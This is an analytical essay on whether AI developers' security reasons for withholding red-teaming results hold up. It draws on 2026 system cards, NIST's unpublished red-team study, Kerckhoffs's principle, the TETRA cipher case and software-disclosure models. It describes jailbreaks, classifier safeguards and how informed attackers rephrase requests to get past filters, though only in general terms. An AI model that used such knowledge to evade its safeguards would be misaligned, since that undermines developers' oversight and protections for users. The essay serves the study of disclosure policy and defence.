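# Security reasons for keeping AI red-teaming results and incident details secret, and how to test them

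## What do AI developers keep secret, and what security reasons do they give?

AI developers test their models for dangerous behaviour and weak protections, and investigate when something goes wrong. They publish part of what they find, mostly in system cards, which are documents issued with new models to describe their tests, risks and protections. Some developers also publish risk reports, which use evidence to argue how much risk their models pose. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in its February 2026 risk report that it expected to publish one every three to six months, and that these reports would cover its security controls and safeguards as well as its models.

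Both kinds of document leave things out, and developers often give security as the reason, because attackers could use the missing details. Sometimes that is clearly a good reason. For example, a company that has found a way to break into a popular web browser should not publish the instructions before the browser's maker has fixed the flaw. But a developer could give the same reason for withholding a test result that was merely embarrassing, and readers who cannot see what was left out have no direct way to tell the two cases apart.

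### The basic terms

Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail or misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. In autumn 2024, for example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a pilot of a testing programme called ARIA. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 members of the public enrolled. They tried to get a meal planner to give harmful food advice, a travel adviser to propose nonsensical trips, and a film and television assistant to give away endings. NIST's *ARIA Red Teamer Orientation* describes their job as making an application fail its "redlines", the limits NIST had set for it.

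The film assistant can also illustrate the next few terms if we treat spoilers as dangerous. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. Examples include training the assistant to refuse and adding a classifier, a separate program that reads questions and answers and blocks some of them. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. For example, a viewer might get the assistant to reveal a film's ending by claiming to be writing the subtitles. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of harmful request, such as requests for spoilers, poisons and passwords.

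A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use, whether or not anyone has used it, such as a faulty window latch. An exploit is a working method or piece of code that uses a vulnerability, such as lifting the latch with a bent wire. Security researchers call a vulnerability a zero-day if the product's maker does not yet know about it. An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, is misused, or acts outside its permissions. For example, an email assistant might delete its owner's tax records while tidying the inbox.

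Much of this knowledge originates inside companies. Kennedy and colleagues point out that AI laboratories employ most of the people who can do expert red-teaming at scale. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask whose interests such testing protects in *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), which draws on 26 interviews and observations of three public exercises. Their question also applies to secrecy, because the people who decide what to publish usually work for the company that the findings concern.

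### What the system cards of 2026 published and withheld

A developer that finds a flaw can publish or withhold at least six things: that the flaw exists, how often attacks succeed, the class of attack, the exact method, the design of the safeguard, and the facts and timing of any incident. Some of these help an attacker much more than others. He can use the exact wording of a jailbreak immediately, while a success rate helps him judge whether repeated attempts might work.

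OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the most instructive card because the case for secrecy should be strong here. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI says this means that Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

| Kind of information | What OpenAI published about Astra | What it held back |
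|---|---|---|
| That a flaw exists | Its searches found new jailbreaks that drew out help with writing exploits; Astra found zero-days in a browser and an operating system | The number of new jailbreaks; the names of the products |
| How often attacks succeed | Refusal rates against a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, such as 91.5% for cyber requests and 98.2% for the most severe biological ones | Success rates for the new jailbreaks |
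| Class of attack | General types, such as harmful jobs split into innocent-looking pieces, or hijacked accounts of trusted users | The type to which the new jailbreaks belong |
| Exact method | Nothing on the new jailbreaks or the zero-days | The wording of the jailbreaks; the mechanics of the exploits |
| Design of the safeguard | An outline of each layer | The fuller account in an internal Safeguards Report |
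| Facts and timing of an incident | That an incident involving the company Hugging Face led to stricter controls | The detailed account, which OpenAI placed in a separate technical report |

OpenAI outlines Astra's safeguards more fully than one might expect. Training teaches Astra to refuse harmful requests. In higher-risk uses, classifiers monitor the model's internal activity as it writes and pause the answer if they detect patterns that suggest harmful content is coming. A separate check then blocks the answer or lets it resume. In every conversation, a fast classifier also checks for biological, chemical and cyber topics and sends anything it flags to a slower reasoning model, which compares the answer with a list of forbidden kinds of help. OpenAI evidently judged that knowing all this would not enable attackers to break the system.

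OpenAI gives several reasons for withholding the rest, and some are better than others. It withholds product names, configurations and exploit mechanics "to reduce risk to systems that may remain unpatched". That reason is specific, and it stops applying once the makers have patched their products. OpenAI gives a similar reason for withholding details from Sandbox Bench, an internal test with 22 break-in challenges in which all but one of the vulnerabilities were zero-days. It says it is withholding details of the affected software while it works through disclosure with the makers.

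OpenAI gives a less specific reason for withholding its biological threat scenarios. It wrote three, each pairing a different pathogen with a different kind of attacker, and does not publish their details "because they may pose information hazards". An information hazard is true information whose spread could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A detailed scenario for a biological attack could easily be one. OpenAI showed the scenarios to selected outsiders for comment.

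The weakest security reason is used to withhold the most material. OpenAI describes the public account of its safeguards as a summary of an internal report that contains additional details "not suitable for public disclosure (such as information potentially useful to attackers)". OpenAI gives no end date for withholding these details and doesn't indicate how much of the internal report they make up. The words "such as" also mean that OpenAI may be withholding some details for other reasons.

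OpenAI does not say how many new jailbreaks its automated searches found, and it gives no reason for leaving the number out. It does estimate that one measured portion of the search used 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. A count alone seems unlikely to help an attacker, but it would help readers judge how much weakness the search had exposed. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's post about preparing the release, also gives no count. It says that intensive automated red-teaming had found universal jailbreaks in connection with the previous model, GPT-5.6, and that OpenAI had improved its coverage of them.

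Anthropic's practice is similar. In June 2026 it released one underlying model in two forms, Claude Mythos 5 for selected partners and Claude Fable 5, with extra safeguards, for the public. In the system card, Anthropic concludes from internal and external red-teaming that breaking its cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", conceding that flaws exist. Its September system card for the successor models links to a redacted risk report from August 2026. Unlike a summary, a redacted report at least shows readers that a fuller text exists and that someone cut it.

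Some information is left out of system cards for reasons other than security. *Behold Mythos!* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic did not disclose the two models' parameter counts, architecture, or training data and methods. A rival laboratory would want these details at least as much as a criminal would.

### Results with and without safeguards

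To interpret a test result, readers need to know whether the safeguards were on. A test with the safeguards off measures what the model can do, while a test with them on measures what an ordinary user can get out of it. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that developers should report both, which it calls pre-mitigation and post-mitigation evaluations.

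A small experiment in that work shows why. FAR.AI had no access to models without safeguards, so it approximated a test of dangerous knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough to pass the filters. Two OpenAI models of the time, o1 and GPT-4o, both answered 70–75% correctly. FAR.AI then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with half of them, and o1 with fewer than 15%. The two models look equally dangerous if a reader sees only the knowledge scores, while the compliance rates alone make o1 look much like a model that knows far less chemistry. That reader would miss how much depended on o1's safeguards holding. FAR.AI calls its cut-off scores arbitrary and the exercise a proof of concept, but this problem of interpretation does not depend on the cut-offs.

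The 2026 cards give starker examples. One of OpenAI's biological tests consists of 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, and its warning line is the expert baseline of 80%. Astra scored 63.33%, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, which gives an upper bound on what the model knows, the score rose to 90.00%, above the warning line.

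OpenAI compared Astra's performance on cyber tasks under ordinary access and under Daybreak Blue, a programme that relaxes some safeguards for vetted defenders. Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks that required writing proof-of-concept exploits under ordinary access and 92% under Daybreak Blue. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* card reports a comparable gap between Mythos 5 without safeguards and Fable 5. On tasks such as exploit development, Mythos 5 scores far ahead of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers detect cyber requests and route them to the older model.

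Someone who saw only the figures with safeguards would conclude that Astra is nearly useless for writing exploits, while someone who saw only the figures without safeguards would conclude that OpenAI had given everyone a tool that writes them. The gap between the two sets indicates how much depends on the safeguards, and so how much damage a good jailbreak or a stolen defender's account could do. An attacker may also learn from the gap that unrestricted access is worth getting, but not how to get it, so withholding either set is hard to justify on security grounds.

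### The secrecy argument

None of the reasons quoted above is a complete argument. A complete one would have to start from a particular detail, such as the wording of a jailbreak, and arrive at the conclusion that the developer should withhold it because publishing it would help attackers. It needs five premises:

1. Attackers do not have the detail and would not soon find it.
2. The detail would materially help them.
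3. That harm outweighs what defenders, users and overseers would gain from publication.
4. No narrower form of release would avoid the harm.
5. The withheld material really is of this kind, and security is the real reason for withholding it.

This secrecy argument fails if any of its premises is false. If a jailbreak is already circulating on a forum, attackers have it, and secrecy mostly keeps it from defenders. A detail that only confirms what every competent attacker assumes does not materially help them. Even a detail that does help attackers may be worth publishing if it lets defenders fix the vulnerability, customers avoid a weak product, or a regulator see that a company's assurances are wrong. The developer may also be able to release the detail later, in part, or to a few trusted people, as OpenAI did when it showed its biological scenarios to outside experts.

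OpenAI's stated reason about unpatched systems largely meets these demands. In the browser test, Astra took 29 hours to build a working exploit for a version that turned out to lack some protections, and another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. Such an exploit would help an attacker a great deal. The flaws were previously unknown, although an attacker with a comparable model might find them in a similar time. OpenAI has told the makers about the flaws, and they are the defenders best placed to act.

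The phrase "potentially useful to attackers" gives a much weaker reason for secrecy. It covers only whether the detail would help an attacker, and it sets a far lower bar than the argument requires. Almost any true statement about a safeguard could help someone defeat it, including the outline that OpenAI chose to publish.

### Motives other than security

The fifth premise concerns the developer as well as the detail, and it can fail in two ways. A company may withhold harmless material along with the dangerous material. Or the material may be dangerous but the company may be withholding it for another reason, which gives others little reason to trust its judgement about when the danger has passed. The other motives that come up repeatedly are competition, liability, reputation and politics.

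Competitive and safety motives can be so closely mixed that the company itself might struggle to separate them. Anthropic did not want outsiders using Fable 5 to build frontier AI systems, so it announced in the model's card that in a narrow set of cases it would alter users' queries and steer the model's answers without telling the users. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), a review on the forum LessWrong, finds legitimate reasons for the restriction, partly competitive and partly about safety, but calls the concealment a serious mistake. After a strong public reaction, Anthropic changed course within 48 hours, and users can now see when a classifier sends them to the older model. Anthropic may have accepted some loss of protection to quiet the protest, but since it dropped the secrecy so quickly, it probably did not think the secrecy was very important.

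Some critics make the broader charge that laboratories withhold research that would make everyone's models safer, because the results give them a competitive edge or would embarrass them. These critics mostly exclude jailbreaks and safeguard weaknesses, which they accept could be dangerous to publish, and focus on ordinary safety methods and findings. If these stay private, other laboratories waste effort repeating the work or go ahead without it. The evidence that laboratories withhold such research is suggestive at best. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and former researchers told the newspaper that the company had grown wary of publishing work that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. Anthropic staff describe researchers there as generally free to publish, though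 the effort of writing up results limits what they release. That effort, or results too minor to justify a paper, may explain most of what stays unpublished. Where laboratories do withhold ordinary safety research for competitive or reputational reasons, security doesn't justify the secrecy, because this research gives attackers little or no help.

Developers may also want secrecy to limit liability and protect their reputation. A claimant's lawyer can use a published finding that a company knew of a flaw, and a frank account of a model's bad behaviour can lead to hostile headlines. Non-disclosure agreements in programmes that pay outsiders to find flaws can serve any of these purposes as well as security.

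NIST, a US government agency, has been accused of withholding red-teaming results, reportedly for political reasons. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* (2025) says that NIST and the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran a two-day exercise in October 2024, at a conference on machine learning and information security in Arlington, Virginia. Red-teamers attacked several AI systems, including Llama, Meta's freely downloadable language model, and an avatar generator from the company Synthesia. They found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Llama, for instance, would share information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. The red-teamers also found that some categories in NIST's own risk framework were too vague to use.

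The participants wrote a report that was never published. Several people familiar with the matter told the magazine WIRED that officials had held it back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee added that publishing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden. One participant suspected hostility to work on diversity and inclusion. NIST and its parent department declined to comment. These claims come from a handful of mostly anonymous sources, who disagree on exactly what the political objection was. A participant has since confirmed that the report went unpublished in a short blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), which notes that the date was January 2025 and invites readers to draw their own conclusions.

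The organisers described the exercise's design a year later, in an October 2025 paper by Kennedy and colleagues, several of whom work at Humane Intelligence. Four companies submitted systems, and two teams attacked them under six categories of risk. The teams were chosen from the 30 best performers in the earlier ARIA pilot. Kennedy and colleagues do not list the 139 findings. They name NIST as the partner in the pilot, but for the Arlington event they mention only "an undisclosed U.S. government partner".

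None of the accounts mentions security as the reason for not publishing the report, although that reason would have been easy to give. The report documented working methods of attacking real products, and Meta cannot recall the copies of Llama that people have already downloaded. Company representatives had attended the event, so developers had some chance to learn of the flaws, while the public learned of them only from the press. NIST could also have published the results in a safer form, giving the rates and classes of attack without the working prompts. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has since published *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, on a later contest that it organised with the testing company Gray Swan and others. This makes it harder to believe that the 2024 report went unpublished because of its subject matter alone.

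## What does Kerckhoffs's principle require, and what does it leave secret?

OpenAI keeps the fuller account of Astra's safeguards private partly because attackers might find it useful. Cryptographers have distrusted such reasons for more than a century. They hold to Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, a short secret that its users can change. The principle falls well short of ruling out all secrecy about how a system works, though people often cite it for that.

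### Kerckhoffs's rule and Shannon's maxim

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born teacher of German in Paris, distinguishes a few people exchanging secret letters for a short time from an army whose commanders must write to one another indefinitely. He sets six requirements for the army's cipher. The second, which became famous, is that the system must not require secrecy ("qu'il n'exige pas le secret") and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble ("qu'il puisse sans inconvénient tomber entre les mains de l'ennemi").

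By "secret", Kerckhoffs means the physical parts of the system, such as tables, dictionaries and machines, not the key. The French army was then using a code dictionary, which replaces words and phrases with numbers. If many officers were to write in cipher, each would have to carry a copy, and the enemy might capture one in any battle even if nobody was a traitor. Kerckhoffs complained that the need for secrecy practically restricted ciphers to commanders-in-chief. For the same reason, he rejected an ingenious device with a rotating metal grille, although recent improvements seemed to have made its messages unbreakable.

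The American mathematician Claude Shannon built the same idea into a mathematical theory of ciphers in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He treats a cipher as a family of transformations Tᵢ, where the key i selects the transformation that turns a message M into an enciphered message E = TᵢM. Shannon assumes that "the enemy knows the system being used", meaning that the enemy knows the whole family and the probability of each key, but not which key was chosen.

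Shannon defended the assumption that the enemy knows the system against the expected objection that real enemies often know less. He argued that it is pessimistic and therefore safe, and realistic in the long run because a designer must expect the enemy to find the system out eventually. He added that uncertainty about the design can count as part of the key. For example, a codebreaker who doesn't know which of three types of cipher produced a message can treat the type as the first part of the key and the setting for that type as the rest.

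This allows a rough estimate of how much security a hidden design adds. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possible keys. If the codebreaker must also consider two other types of cipher with as many keys each, hiding the type triples his search. Adding two binary digits to the key would quadruple the original search. An unusual design would be much harder to guess, but the codebreaker needn't guess it if he can buy or steal a device that contains it.

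### Why security should rest on the key

The main practical reason for the rule is that a key is easier to replace than a cipher. If the enemy captures one unit's key, that unit can agree on a new one and protect its later messages. But if the enemy learns that the cipher itself is weak, everyone who uses it needs a new cipher, and perhaps new equipment and training. They may have to keep using the old cipher in the meantime.

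Kerckhoffs thought that being able to change keys was essential, but that changing them wasn't always easy. He called this ability "un avantage trompeur", a deceptive advantage that nobody should count on during a long campaign. Some authorities had argued that a breakable cipher was good enough if it held for three or four hours, since military orders soon go out of date and the army could always change the key. Kerckhoffs answered that some messages matter for longer, and that an enemy who works out a key can instantly read everything else sent with it. So a cipher needs a strong design even if its key can be changed.

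### Three claims about secret designs

Security through obscurity means relying on attackers not knowing how a system works. Arguments about it often run together three different claims:

- Security should not depend on keeping the design secret.
- Keeping the design secret adds nothing to security.
- Designers must publish their designs.

Kerckhoffs's principle requires only that a system's security not depend on keeping its design secret. It does not require anyone to publish the design. Secrecy can still add protection, because a system that would stay secure if captured may be harder to attack if the enemy never captures it.

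Even critics of obscurity accept that it can help. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) draw on lessons from the computer security community to argue for more openness in AI development. Yet they call the idea that hiding a system helps protect it "in a technical sense correct". If engineers build in the best protections they know and don't describe them, an attacker may first have to work out how the system operates. Hall and colleagues object to relying on obscurity as the main protection, which they consider risky at best and a source of false confidence at worst. NIST's guidance on cyber resilience similarly lists deception, including obfuscation, as one technique to use alongside many others.

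Kerckhoffs himself urged the war ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach in public, that students could explain to anyone, and that neighbouring countries could copy. This openness goes beyond his second rule, and he justified it separately, arguing that officers who had studied ciphers and codebreaking would avoid the blunders that give away keys. Hall and colleagues also say that their principles do not require designers to disclose every detail.

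The rule does help readers interpret a developer's security reason. If a developer says that publishing a design would make attacks somewhat easier, its system may still satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle. If it says that publication would defeat the protection, it has admitted that the system violates the principle. Keeping the design secret for a while may still be right, because publication would do real harm, but the developer has a weakness to repair and no guarantee that the secret will last. OpenAI's phrase "potentially useful to attackers" could describe either a design that makes attacks somewhat easier or one whose publication would defeat the protection.

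### The argument from outside scrutiny

A general case for publishing designs needs a different argument, which is that outsiders find flaws that insiders miss or don't report. Kerckhoffs told a story about misplaced confidence in ciphers. During the Russo-Turkish war, an enciphered dispatch reached the French war ministry while the official in charge of ciphers was away. The minister didn't know the key, so he asked a staff officer, who was his son, to try to read the dispatch without it. The officer succeeded within hours. Kerckhoffs blamed such overconfidence partly on the lack of serious work on codebreaking.

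Such work is now common in computer security. Hall and colleagues describe how companies pay outsiders to report flaws and how researchers publish papers on attacks, often after giving the maker time to respond. They stress that the vulnerability is the flaw in the system, not the published attack. If a company suppresses the paper, its system still has the flaw, and other designers lose the chance to avoid it.

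Unlike Kerckhoffs's rule, the argument for outside scrutiny depends on who studies the design and whether its maker fixes the flaws they find. Attackers can study a published design too, and nobody may bother to study it for the defenders. Hall and colleagues cite the security writer Bruce Schneier's warning that open code improves security only if people examine it and developers fix bugs promptly. Outside scrutiny is therefore a good reason to publish where there are competent outsiders and a maker who can act on what they find.

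### Mifare Classic and TETRA

The company now called NXP introduced the Mifare Classic, a chip for contactless cards, in the mid-1990s. It used a secret cipher with a short, 48-bit key. The cipher stayed secret for more than a decade, until Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz showed in December 2007 that they had reconstructed much of it from microscope photographs of the chip. Researchers at Radboud University in Nijmegen then recovered the whole cipher and found weaknesses that let them quickly work out a card's keys and copy the card. A Dutch court refused to stop them from publishing. By then, operators were using the chip in London's Oyster cards, the Dutch national transport card and passes for many buildings, and attackers could now forge all of these.

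TETRA, a 1995 radio standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), shows more clearly what a secret design can conceal. Police forces, armies, railways and power companies use it in more than 100 countries. ETSI published most of the standard but kept the ciphers secret. Manufacturers had to sign non-disclosure agreements to see them and had to make them hard to extract from the radios.

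In *All cops are broadcasting*, Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023) describe how they extracted three of the four ciphers from a Motorola radio and its software after more than two decades of secrecy. One of them, TEA1, officially has an 80-bit key but compresses it to 32 bits before using it. That leaves about 4.3 billion possible keys, roughly 280 trillion times fewer than a full 80-bit key would allow. A single consumer graphics card tried them all in about 52 seconds.

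The weakness hidden by the secrecy was deliberate. The website Crypto Museum reports, citing one of the developers, that the shorter key was a condition of export approval and was clearly visible in the code. Members of ETSI's expert group who had not designed the cipher also evaluated it. Insiders could therefore have seen the weakness, but customers had no one who was free to tell them about it.

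Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired ETSI's committee for TETRA, defended the arrangement to the journalist Kim Zetter in *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*. He said governments had strongly recommended keeping the ciphers secret, and that obscurity is "also a way of maintaining security". He also thought 32 bits would probably have been enough 25 years earlier. Midnight Blue, the security company where the three researchers work, answered such claims by running the attack on a laptop from 1998.

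Zetter suggested to Murgatroyd that ETSI could have kept the cipher private and still told customers the key's true strength. He replied that customers were responsible for checking that their systems were secure enough, though he conceded that this was difficult with a private cipher. Her suggestion seems right. Disclosing the true key length might have encouraged attackers, but they would still have needed to obtain the cipher, and a power company could have responded by adding its own encryption.

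At least some outsiders had probably known about the weakness for years. *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a news story that says the flaws "remained unknown" because of the secrecy, which is too simple. Computer Weekly describes a leaked 2006 US diplomatic cable about an Italian company that wanted to sell TETRA equipment to Iranian organisations. The Italians reportedly told the Americans not to worry, because the encryption had less than 40 bits. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum had also obtained TEA1 from an anonymous source and found the same flaw, but they told Meijer and colleagues that they did not plan to publish it. If governments and at least one university group could learn of the weakness, ETSI had little reason to assume that hostile intelligence services could not.

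Throughout this time, TEA1's flaws exposed its users, including operators of critical infrastructure around the world and some police and military organisations outside Europe. Midnight Blue has no hard evidence that anyone exploited the flaws, but a listener who only records and decrypts radio traffic leaves no trace. Recovery was also slow. Meijer and colleagues concluded that nobody could repair TEA1 and keep it compatible with existing radios. A network that switched to another cipher had to replace or update every device, and could not securely run both ciphers side by side.

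TETRA also gives reason not to rely too heavily on publication. Another critical flaw let an attacker trick a radio into reusing part of its encryption, whichever cipher it used. Meijer and colleagues say that researchers could have found this flaw in the published parts of the standard, but apparently nobody had reported it. They suspect that the secret parts discouraged people from studying the rest, which is plausible but hard to test. Murgatroyd defended ETSI by saying that only the TEA1 flaw involved the secret algorithms. That is an overstatement, because a weakness in how TETRA disguises radio identities was in the secret authentication algorithms.

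ETSI soon changed its mind. In November 2023 it announced that it would publish all the ciphers, including three that it had introduced in 2022 and also kept secret. It now said that public scrutiny lets people find and deal with flaws before a cipher is widely used. Alich, Askeland and colleagues (2024) published the first in-depth public analysis of TEA3, a cipher with an odd internal table that had worried some cryptographers. They listed TEA1 and TEA7, one of the new ciphers, as obviously weakened.

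These two cases can't show how often secret designs fail. A secret cipher doesn't become a famous example if nobody has extracted it, if researchers examined it and found nothing interesting enough to write about, or if an intelligence agency has quietly broken it. Counting these missing cases could raise or lower the failure rate. TETRA gives a mixed result, since Meijer and colleagues found no serious weakness in the core of the other two ciphers they extracted. The cases do show that a design is hard to keep secret once millions of devices contain it, and that a serious weakness can survive for decades in a secret design. Meijer and colleagues add that a system can remain secure after the secret is lost if its security does not rely on it.

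### What counts as the key in an AI safeguard?

Legitimate users of a cipher have the key and attackers don't. There are too many possible keys to guess, and users can replace a key after it leaks. Most safeguards on a public chatbot have no equivalent of a key. The attacker uses the same interface as everyone else, so the safeguard has to distinguish dangerous requests from innocent ones without a shared secret.

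The most closely guarded secret in an AI system is usually the model's weights, the billions of numbers it learns in training that determine how it behaves. They are more like what a key protects than like a key. Someone who steals them can run the model on their own computers without the developer's classifiers and can try to train away its refusals. The developer could train a new model at great expense, but the thief would still have the old one. Developers have good reason to guard the weights, but describing a classifier or reporting a jailbreak's success rate does not reveal them.

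A classifier's rules are more like a design than a key. A developer could edit a list of forbidden kinds of help, like the one OpenAI uses for Astra, in an afternoon, though it would then have to retest the classifier and perhaps retrain it. The larger difficulty is that the new rules would have to resemble the old ones, because a leak doesn't change which kinds of help are dangerous. Users can also learn much about the rules from which requests the system blocks. The exact wording might still show an attacker where the borderline cases lie, which is a limited reason to withhold it.

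The decision threshold is easy to change, but it makes a poor secret key. Suppose the film assistant from the previous section gives each question a score from 0 to 1 for the risk of a spoiler and blocks everything above 0.8. Its developer could change that number in minutes. But if the threshold has two decimal places, there are only about a hundred possible values, compared with about 10²⁴ for an 80-bit key, and most of them are useless because they would lead to harmful answers or frustrated customers. At 0.99 the assistant would give away nearly every ending, and at 0.05 it would refuse to say who plays the villain. An attacker also doesn't need to know the number if he can keep rephrasing a question until one version gets an answer.

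A known jailbreak is a flaw in the defence, not a part of it. Knowing one is like knowing that a certain make of lock opens if you hit it in the right place. The developer may be able to block the exact wording within hours, but repairing the underlying weakness could require new training, and variations may still work. A universal jailbreak will probably take even more work to fix, because it gets past the safeguards on many subjects. Kerckhoffs's principle gives no reason to publish a jailbreak that still works, because it concerns how to design a system, not when to reveal a flaw in it. A developer can withhold the wording during repairs without violating the principle, provided that it treats secrecy as a way to gain time.

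Some AI safeguards do have a proper key. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme, for example, has to tell its vetted defenders apart from everyone else. The password or security device that protects a member's account can serve as the key, since an attacker who knew exactly how the programme worked would still need it. If an account were stolen, OpenAI could cancel it and issue new credentials. A developer should be able to describe this kind of access control in some detail without weakening it much.

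Hiding the design may provide a larger share of the protection when a safeguard has no key. A cryptographer can publish a good cipher because the key still protects the messages, but the builder of a classifier has no such fallback. A developer could argue that this makes Kerckhoffs's principle irrelevant to such safeguards, but the difficulty of replacing a leaked secret is still a reason not to depend on one. If a classifier works only because attackers don't understand it, one talkative employee or patient user could cause a failure that takes months of retraining to repair. Some measures, such as suspending accounts that repeatedly ask for dangerous help, can work even when attackers know about them, and a developer without a key has all the more reason to use them.

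### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Machine-learning researchers apply Shannon's assumption when they test defences. They generally hold that testers should use adaptive attacks, which means knowing how the defence works and changing their methods to suit it. Suppose the developer of the film assistant adds a filter that blocks any question containing the word "ending", then tests it with old jailbreaks that all happen to contain that word. The filter stops every one, but this shows only that the old jailbreaks no longer work. A tester who knew about the filter would ask about the final scene instead.

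A test against informed attackers is also more useful because a defence that withstands people who know how it works should withstand equally skilled people who don't. A defence that has only withstood uninformed testers may fail once attackers learn how it works. Hiding the filter would slow some attackers down, and experiments can measure by how much, but the developer would still need to know how well the filter holds up once they have worked it out.

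Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the developer can keep a safeguard's design unpublished and explain it to testers in confidence. But readers need to know what the testers knew and whether they could adapt their attacks. OpenAI's refusal rates for a fixed set of jailbreak prompts indicate little about an attacker who studies Astra's safeguards and tries something new. The unpublished success rates from OpenAI's automated searches would be more informative.

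## When does publishing a software flaw help attackers more than defenders?

Whether publishing a software flaw helps attackers more than defenders depends mostly on how likely attackers are to find the flaw anyway, how long the maker takes to fix it, and how many users install the fix. Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't settle whether someone who finds a flaw should publish it. Software security researchers have argued about that for decades and measured some of the quantities involved. Their work bears on the first three premises of the secrecy argument: that attackers would not soon find the detail themselves, that it would materially help them, and that this harm outweighs what everyone else would gain from publication.

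### A hidden pit and a firewall

Computer security experts like to say "there is no security through obscurity", while a Second World War slogan was "loose lips sink ships". In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the legal scholar Peter Swire tries to work out when each is right. He rates a disclosure on two scales: how much it helps attackers, by pointing out a weakness they would have missed, and how much it helps defenders, by showing them how to fix the weakness or by alerting more of them to it. Together the scales give four cases.

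| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| **Little help to attackers** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Much help to attackers** | Military | Information sharing |

A street map is in the public domain because another copy changes little for anyone. The location of land mines is a military secret because an army has little to learn from outsiders about its own defences, as Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) point out in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. Banks that warn one another about a new type of fraud are sharing information that would also help a copycat. In the open-source case, outsiders can improve a program's code, and attackers gain little from seeing it.

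Swire thinks software falls into the military case less often than physical defences do, because attackers can probe it repeatedly and share what they learn. If soldiers dig a pit across the path to their fort and cover it with branches, the first attackers to come that way fall in, so secrecy helps the soldiers a great deal. If one attacker escapes and tells the others, the next party walks around the pit. A firewall is a program that filters the traffic entering a network. An attacker can send it thousands of probes with almost no effort, note which ones get through, and pass the results to other attackers. The attacker can soon work out many of the firewall's rules, even if the owner has kept them secret.

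Hiding a defence therefore works best against a first attack. It works less well the more often attackers can try, the more they learn from each attempt, and the more they talk to one another. According to Swire, attackers can repeatedly probe firewalls, mass-market software and encryption algorithms. He still recommends secrecy for passwords and keys, and thinks it can help with surveillance, where the people being watched may never find out.

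Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, objected on a mailing list to a draft of the article, which claimed that cybersecurity and physical security have no necessary differences (Aitel, 2004). He argued that you would know if someone had stolen your chair today, but you might not know if someone had hacked you. This is a good objection to the general claim, but it makes secrecy about software look even less reliable. An attacker can buy a program and study it at home, where the defender can't see, so the defender can't tell when the secret is out.

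A more serious limitation is that the model has no numbers. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure*, a blog post that praises the article, calls the model "semi-mathematical" because it ranks factors only as high or low. Those rankings are enough to judge the case of land mines. But publishing a serious flaw in a popular browser would help both attackers and defenders a lot, and the model provides no way to tell which would gain more.

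### Anderson's equivalence result

In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson mathematically compares how much publishing a program's source code helps attackers and defenders. He concludes that under certain assumptions it helps them equally.

Anderson starts with a program that contains many bugs, each of which testers find at a different rate. If bug *i* has rate Eᵢ, the chance that it is still undetected after *t* random tests is e^(−Eᵢt). Testers find the easy bugs early, while the hard ones can survive for years. Adding up the effects of the remaining bugs, Anderson finds that the chance of the next test causing a failure is roughly K/t, where K depends on the quality of the original code, so doubling the testing roughly halves the failure rate.

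Now suppose that the code is secret, which makes each bug λ times harder to find. If the testers had the code and the attacker doesn't, the attacker's chance of success with each attempt falls to K/λt, and secrecy has helped. But if the testers also worked without the code, their *t* tests did only as much good as t/λ tests with it. The two effects cancel:

K / (λ × t/λ) = K/t

For example, suppose K is 1 and secrecy makes bugs four times harder to find. If testers spend 10,000 hours on an open program, an attacker will then need about 10,000 hours to find a flaw. If they spend 10,000 hours on a closed program, they find only as many flaws as they would in 2,500 hours of open testing. An attacker with the code could then find a remaining flaw in about 2,500 hours, but an attacker without it needs four times as long, or about 10,000 hours, the same as for the open program.

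Anderson argues that outsiders soon contribute far more to testing than a company's own testers, who have the code, even if λ is 100. Dozens of insiders may test a large commercial product, but tens of thousands of outsiders then try it without the code. This argument seems right for a mass-market product but is less convincing for a specialised system with few outside users, where insiders may do most of the testing.

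Anderson assumes that there are enough bugs for statistics to work, that the bugs are independent and identically distributed, that people find them at random, and that makers fix them immediately. He means the result to draw attention to the ways the real world differs from these assumptions, and he gives many examples.

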